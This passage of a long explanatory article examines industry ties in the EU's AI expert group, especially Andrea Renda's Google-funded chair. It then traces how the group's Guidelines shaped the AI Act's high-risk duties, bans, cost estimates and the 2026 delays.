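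Metzinger wanted to move the debate into the universities, but many of them also take money from technology companies. He criticised the Technical University of Munich for accepting $7.5 million from Facebook for an AI ethics centre. The centre's head, Christoph Lütge, replied that the outcome is what counts, even if one doubts the company's motives. EUobserver found that at least nine of the expert group's academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. It examined Renda and Floridi most closely.

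### Renda's ties to Google

Renda held the "Google Chair of Digital Innovation" at the College of Europe from 2017 to 2020, throughout the expert group's existence. His other employer, CEPS, had dozens of corporate members, each paying €15,000 a year. They included Google, Facebook and Microsoft, which also took part in the task force he chaired.

These ties were public before the group first met. In *Google Chair's Inaugural Lecture Discusses a Google Priority* (April 2018), the Tech Transparency Project accused Renda of publishing papers at CEPS that mirrored Google's positions on competition law without disclosing that Google supported the think tank. It also listed him as an author of at least four Google-funded academic papers, on subjects including copyright and net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally).

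The task force's membership is stronger evidence for the critics than its fees are. According to the announcement, which listed Renda as the contact, taking part cost €1,500 for companies that already belonged to CEPS, €5,000 for other companies, and €300 for NGOs, trade unions and academics. Renda's report lists 39 members, about 30 of them from companies, business associations or consultancies. Google, Facebook and Microsoft all sent staff who worked on government or EU affairs. No member or guest speaker came from a consumer organisation, a trade union or a digital rights group.

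Companies also gained access to officials. CEPS advertised Roberto Viola as a speaker at the second meeting. He headed the Commission department that set up the expert group and chose its members. The final list of guest speakers included his assistant instead, along with several other Commission officials.

Renda told EUobserver that neither the chair nor his work at CEPS "really interfered with my membership". He said he had been an independent member, had acted as one, and had contributed "very proactively" to the group's work. He also said that he had applied successfully for the chair, and that Google had taken no part in the selection and had never interfered in his activities. As an academic, he added, "I really do not take sides with any private or public power."

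Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who has compared the lobbying of technology and tobacco companies, made an argument that would hold even if all of this is true. He told EUobserver that money can have an influence without changing anyone's mind, because critics of large technology companies are less likely to apply for positions that those companies fund. The people who do apply can be completely sincere, but their views become more prominent in universities and policymaking than they would otherwise be.

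Abdalla's account of how funding affects a whole field is persuasive, but it proves little about one person. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat on the group, also receives money from technology companies, yet it criticised the group's industry dominance and pushed for red lines. The argument is a reason for the Commission to consider a panel's balance as well as each member's honesty.

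The Commission required people appointed in a personal capacity to be free of conflicts of interest, and Renda's description of himself as an "independent member" suggests that he was one of them. Its definition of a conflict included any interest that people could "reasonably" perceive as compromising someone's independence. Renda's answer, that Google never interfered, does not address how the funding could be perceived. Applicants also had to declare support that they or their research institution had received from interested companies in the previous five years. A Google-funded chair would seem to count, although declaring an interest did not automatically disqualify anyone.

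Breton wrote that the Commission had scrutinised the declarations, but outsiders cannot check this. The Commission had promised in its call to publish each declaration while the person remained a member, but it refused when EUobserver asked for them, saying they contained personal data. It is therefore unknown whether Renda declared the chair or, if he did, what officials thought of it.

### What his own writing suggests

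Much of Renda's report suited the companies involved. He preferred monitored self-regulation and opposed mandatory standards for now. He cited public commitments by five companies, including Google and IBM, as signs of an improving market, and all five had staff on his task force. He also used advertising, Google's main business, as his example of an activity that a duty to "do good" would wrongly restrict.

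Other parts are harder to reconcile with the charge. He asked for a list of prohibited uses, and he wanted online platforms and social media held to "enhanced diligence", meaning more care than the law expects of an ordinary person. His treatment of liability is the best test of the charge, because the Tech Transparency Project's case centred on liability.

In his inaugural lecture in January 2018, Renda discussed strict liability for the developers of self-driving cars, which would make them pay for harm even if they were not at fault. He mentioned the worry that this would discourage innovation, and the Tech Transparency Project took that as agreement with Google. In the passage it quoted, however, Renda attributed the worry to "one part of the debate", gave the opposing argument, and said that he did not have answers yet.

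Thirteen months later, while still holding the chair, he supported strict liability. If a faulty sensor caused a self-driving car to crash, he wrote, the operator, "e.g. Waymo, or Uber", would pay the victim and could then try to recover the money from the sensor's manufacturer. Waymo and Google have the same parent company, Alphabet, so his choice of example seems inconsistent with an aim of protecting Google.

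A few pages later, though, Renda described the existing EU framework as "largely adequate" and asked mainly for clarification. EU law already made producers strictly liable for defective products, so he was endorsing a principle that Google might dislike while proposing few changes to the law. His report reads like that of an economist who was wary of early regulation but made several exceptions. That view was convenient for Google, but he could easily have held it without Google's money.

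His position on red lines inside the group is unknown. Neither Metzinger nor Pachl mentions him in their published accounts of that dispute. In his report he wrote of "no go's" and "red zones", terms close to those industry members wanted to delete. He also called the draft's section on critical concerns "very useful" and recommended that the group look at his own list of problem cases. He made these remarks in public in February 2019, when the red lines had probably already gone.

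### Whether the makeup shows in the advice

If companies had too much influence, the group's recommendations should show it. Veale, a scholar of technology law at University College London, argued in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020) that the group had paid too little attention to power and infrastructure in the information economy. He also criticised how it framed problems and whose expertise it drew on. His objection matters because a company could follow every recommendation about fairness and transparency and still control the data and computing that everyone else depends on. A panel that included Google and IBM had little incentive to dwell on that. But the omission is weak evidence that companies caused it, and the Commission had asked for advice on AI, not on the market power of technology companies.

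Access Now criticised the group more directly on the day the Policy Recommendations came out. It argued that the group's overriding aim was to get as much AI as possible into use as soon as possible, and that it sacrificed precautions to do so. Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now's representative on the group, wanted "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms" instead. But Access Now welcomed the proposed ban on mass-scale scoring and the call for tighter limits on biometrics.

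Most of the document is industrial policy, and its emphasis on uptake is plain. The Commission is at least partly responsible, because it had asked for investment advice as well as policy advice, and any group with that brief would have written a lot about funding and skills. The brief is a weaker explanation for the caution in the chapter on regulation.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, had the opposite complaint. In *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*, Chivot saw little evidence that Europe was uniquely able to produce ethical AI or that many customers wanted to buy it. She wanted the group to recommend reforming the GDPR. She also objected to the idea of compulsory assessments for some private-sector systems, arguing that assessments should be voluntary and give companies some protection from liability. A panel fully controlled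 by industry would be unlikely to propose compulsory assessments.

Chivot did approve of some things, including regulatory sandboxes and warnings against "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation" and against piling up rules in particular sectors. Renda had made similar points in February, when he argued that new AI rules might duplicate disclosure duties that banks and insurers already had. That does not mean he wrote those passages, since DigitalEurope and the companies on the panel had the same reasons to want them.

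## How much of the group's work reached the AI Act?

Most of the group's seven requirements became legal duties in the AI Act, but only for systems the EU classes as high-risk. These duties will not apply before December 2027. The requirement on societal and environmental well-being stayed almost entirely voluntary. The EU banned some of the uses that group members had wanted to rule out. It took much of the law's structure from its product safety rules.

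### From seven requirements to a law

When the Commission set up the group in 2018, it was not planning a general law on AI. It changed its mind partly because the group pointed out gaps in existing law, civil society organisations demanded binding duties, and some companies wanted legal certainty. In July 2019, three weeks after the group delivered its Policy Recommendations, Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose AI legislation in her first 100 days as Commission president. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission also warned that separate national rules would split the single market, the same worry that had led it to set up the group.

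In February 2020, the Commission published a White Paper for consultation. It reported feedback on the Guidelines that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. For high-risk systems, it proposed five general requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy.

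These requirements became articles of the proposed AI Act in April 2021. In the explanatory memorandum, the European Commission wrote that it had derived them from the group's Guidelines. This is the clearest documented link between the group and the law.

EUobserver counted five of the seven requirements in the proposal. In a footnote, the Commission called environmental and social well-being "aspirational" and "too vague for a legal act and too difficult to operationalise". EUobserver did not name the other missing requirement, which could be accountability or fairness, since neither has its own article.

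The Commission's reason is persuasive for effects on society and democracy, which are hard to measure, but less so for effects on the environment. As Tech Policy Press' *Hope* points out, the final law requires providers of general-purpose models to document a model's energy use or estimate it from the computing power used. Legislators could have required the same for high-risk systems.

The European Parliament tried to go further, voting in June 2023 for an article of general principles covering all AI systems, whatever their risk. The principles came from six of the group's seven headings, all except accountability, and Parliament wanted everyone who builds or uses AI to make their "best efforts" to follow them. High-risk systems would have satisfied the principles by meeting the detailed requirements. The Öko-Institut's *The European Parliament's amendments to the AI Act*, an assessment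 from an environmental point of view, welcomed the inclusion of social and environmental well-being.

The article was dropped during negotiations with the member states. Mantelero (2025) criticises the final law for this kind of omission, arguing that a primarily risk-based approach is weak without key principles at its centre. But a regulator would have struggled to decide whether the maker of a spam filter had made its best efforts on fairness. In 2019, Renda had made a similar objection to the group's unranked list.

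| The group's requirement | Duty for high-risk systems (Articles 9–15) | What those articles leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people can monitor, override and stop the system | A general right to make informed decisions about AI |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15: risk management, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality of training and test data | Privacy, which remains mostly a matter for the GDPR |
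| Transparency | Articles 11–13: technical documentation, logs, instructions for the organisation using the system | Explanations for the people affected, which other articles cover in part |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: checks for bias in the data | Inclusive design and consultation of those affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Nearly all of it |
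| Accountability | No separate article; documentation and logs help | Redress, which other articles and laws cover in part |

Software that sorts CVs, like the hiring tool that compared men's and women's applications, is on the EU's high-risk list. With ALTAI alone, a company could leave a gap in shortlisting rates uncorrected. But once Article 10 applies, the tool's provider will have to examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures to prevent them. The authorities will be able to fine a provider that does not. The EU has still not chosen between competing definitions of fairness.

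### Where the law mentions the group

Legislators named the group in the AI Act's recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no duties. In recital 7, the European Parliament and Council (2024) wrote that the common rules for high-risk systems should take the group's Guidelines into account. In recital 27, they described the Guidelines' seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles" (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

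The main reference to the group's work in the Act's articles is in Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct. The Commission's AI Office and the member states are to encourage codes that may draw on the "Union ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI", a phrase that omits the group's name. The article also covers energy efficiency, inclusive design and accessibility. Companies can therefore choose whether to adopt the parts of the Guidelines that did not become legal duties.

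ALTAI has no official role in proving compliance with the AI Act. A provider that follows harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply. Completing ALTAI does not create this presumption. It could still help a company find problems early or assess a system outside the high-risk category, but it is unclear how many organisations use it today.

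### The bans

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices. Some correspond to the red lines that disappeared from the Guidelines.

| Use | Who wanted it banned | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Metzinger and Bergmann; Renda, unless a human is accountable | Outside the law, which exempts military uses |
| Scoring of citizens | Metzinger and Bergmann; the whole group, if on a mass scale | Banned where it leads to unjustified or unrelated harm |
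| Automated facial identification | Metzinger and Bergmann | Live police use in public places banned, with exceptions |
| AI systems in disguise | Metzinger and Bergmann | Allowed, but people must know that they are dealing with a machine |
| Life-or-death decisions with no human review | Renda, for certain decisions | No specific ban; human oversight if the system is high-risk |

Social scoring is the closest match between the group's work and the Act. In 2021 the Commission proposed to ban it only for public authorities, but the final ban also covers companies. The ban probably covers at least some cases of insurers scoring customers by their social media posts, a practice that worried Renda in 2019.

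The rule on facial identification is much weaker than the ban Metzinger wanted. Police may still use live identification to search for certain missing people and victims, prevent a terrorist attack, or find suspects in serious crimes. They need authorisation and a national law that allows it. Renda, who had not wanted to give up the technology entirely, would probably have preferred this version.

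Other prohibitions go beyond the list that Metzinger described, including bans on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet, and some predictions of whether a person will commit a crime. Renda had listed predictive policing only as a borderline use. The newest ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council added it through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), citing the spread of "nudification" apps.

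### What came from elsewhere

The group supplied many of the subjects the AI Act covers, but the method of enforcement came largely from EU product safety law. Under that law, a manufacturer of certain products, such as medical devices, has to show that they meet set requirements before selling them. It can sometimes check this itself, but otherwise it needs an outside body. It then attaches the CE mark, and national authorities can later withdraw an unsafe product. The AI Act follows the same steps for high-risk systems. A system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its use is on a separate list that includes hiring, education and credit.

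The group wrote ALTAI for both builders and buyers of AI, but the AI Act follows product law and puts most duties on the manufacturer, which it calls the provider, because the provider controls the design. That makes enforcement easier, but a provider may know little about how a hospital or employer will use its system. The Act also gives those users some duties, including, in certain cases, assessing the system's effect on fundamental rights.

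Even the risk-based approach had several sources. In 2019 Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed five levels of risk, with a full or partial ban at the highest. Canada had already tied its government departments' duties to the impact level of their automated decisions.

Neither the group's documents nor the Commission's 2021 proposal contained a separate regime for general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service. The group's omission is understandable, because it finished more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Its seven requirements work best when someone knows what a system is for. A developer can test a hiring tool on job applications, but the maker of a large language model cannot test every use its customers will find. The group's argument about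 artificial general intelligence did not help, since it concerned hypothetical machines.

### What the Commission paid Renda's team to find out

Renda had another way to influence the law after the group's mandate ended. He led a study for the Commission department that had set up the group, with five colleagues at CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the risks of AI, compared policies in other countries, analysed responses to the White Paper, and estimated what the new rules would cost.

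Of the 408 position papers screened, at least 74 called the White Paper's definition of "high-risk" unclear or in need of improvement, and many respondents thought a simple division into high and low risk was too crude. At least 23% broadly agreed with the proposed requirements and at least 12% disagreed, while more than half did not mention them.

For the costs, the team used a model from Germany's Federal Statistical Office. They listed the tasks that each of the White Paper's five requirements would create, estimated how long each task would take, and converted the time into money. They then discussed the results with experts and companies in two workshops, and compared them with the costs of similar procedures, such as those for medical devices. The figures are for one "AI unit", a product that costs an average of €170,000 to develop:

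- training data: €2,763;
- documents and record-keeping: €4,390;
- information for users: €3,627;
- human oversight: €7,764;
- robustness and accuracy: €10,733.

The total is €29,277, or about 17% of the development cost, for a company that does none of this work already. The team expected the figure to be about 36% lower in 2025, or roughly €18,700, after allowing for existing good practice and learning over time. They estimated the cost to the global AI industry at €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in 2025, assuming 10% of AI units would be high-risk.

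Certification would cost more. An outside examination of one product would add €16,800 to €23,000. A company without a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The team left out the cost of external legal advice and consultancy, which could be large for a small firm facing an unfamiliar law.

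Renda did the study under contract, separately from his role on the expert group. As a member of the group, he advised on what the EU should do, whereas in the study he led a team that estimated the cost of requirements the Commission had already chosen. The Commission had an interest in a low estimate because it wanted to propose the law, but the team published its assumptions, so others could challenge them. It is unclear whether the estimates changed anything in the proposal.

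### The dispute over the costs

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that had criticised the group's focus on ethics, used the study to argue that the law would be very expensive. In *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe*, it estimated that the law would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025 and warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product.

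CEPS replied in September 2021 with *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. It objected that the think tank had applied the 17% to all spending on AI, when the main requirements covered only high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of all AI systems. CEPS added that many companies would already be doing part of the work. It made a similar objection to the think tank's claim that sectors worth €3.4 trillion were high-risk. In education, for example, the proposal covered only systems that assess students or decide who is admitted.

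CEPS was right about the €30 billion figure. But its own total depends heavily on its assumption of a 10% share, which it accepted researchers could challenge. If the share were between 5% and 15%, the same method would give a total between about €0.8 billion and €5 billion.

The argument about small firms is more evenly balanced. CEPS thought the think tank had added the highest set-up cost of a quality management system to a year's maintenance, which comes to €401,400. It pointed out that only a company with no such system would pay the full set-up cost, and that later products could share the system. Tech Monitor reported that a Commission official rejected the figure too. But the think tank was worried about start-ups with one product and no quality system. By CEPS's own estimates, such a company would pay more for the quality system than the €170,000 it had spent on developing the product.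 Nobody can compare these figures with real bills until the high-risk duties apply.

### The law in late 2026

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. The first eight bans have applied since February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the remaining rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, but not those for high-risk systems.

In July 2026 the EU adopted a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the separate list, such as hiring and education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament, and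 by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management.

Articles 9 to 15, which contain most of the group's requirements, will start to apply more than eight years after the Guidelines came out. Even then, high-risk systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments also removed AI in machinery from the Act's direct requirements, leaving it mainly to machinery law.

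Some changes address the costs that Renda's team identified. Small firms may use a simplified form for technical documentation, and small and medium-sized firms that are not tied to larger groups may meet parts of the quality management duty more simply. Another change helps companies test for bias. For example, a company may use data on applicants' ethnic origin to test whether a tool discriminates if no other data will do, but it must follow strict safeguards and delete the data afterwards.

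Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic. She thinks the law over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only gained time. Others want the EU to use its existing powers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement, while the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

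### Renda's view of the result

In a podcast description, the news outlet Euractiv introduced Renda as someone who had worked on the AI Act "since its conception" and had advised EU policymakers during the negotiations. That advice was separate from both the expert group and the cost study, and Euractiv did not specify in the description which changes, if any, resulted from it.

Renda discussed the finished law in August 2025 in *Europe's AI moment*, an episode of Future is Blue. According to the episode summary, he considered the law bold but complex, and thought its global influence might be limited without more investment and innovation. He called for corporate accountability, a stronger civil society and better digital literacy. He also wanted a large European research initiative, a "CERN for AI" modelled on the physics laboratory near Geneva. He was optimistic about AI in science and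 sustainability.

Much of this fits what he wrote in 2019, when he already doubted that the EU could count on repeating the GDPR's global success. His hopes for science and sustainability resemble the public goals in his Level 3, and the division between binding duties and voluntary codes resembles his proposal to separate legal requirements from good practice.

The AI Act's binding rules are harder to reconcile with Renda's earlier position. In 2019 he preferred monitored self-regulation for most of the market, whereas the Act requires high-risk systems to meet detailed standards before they go on sale. He had left room for stronger measures if companies fell short, so supporting the law would not directly contradict that position. But the Commission proposed it only two years after the final Guidelines, which left little time for the observation period he had wanted first.
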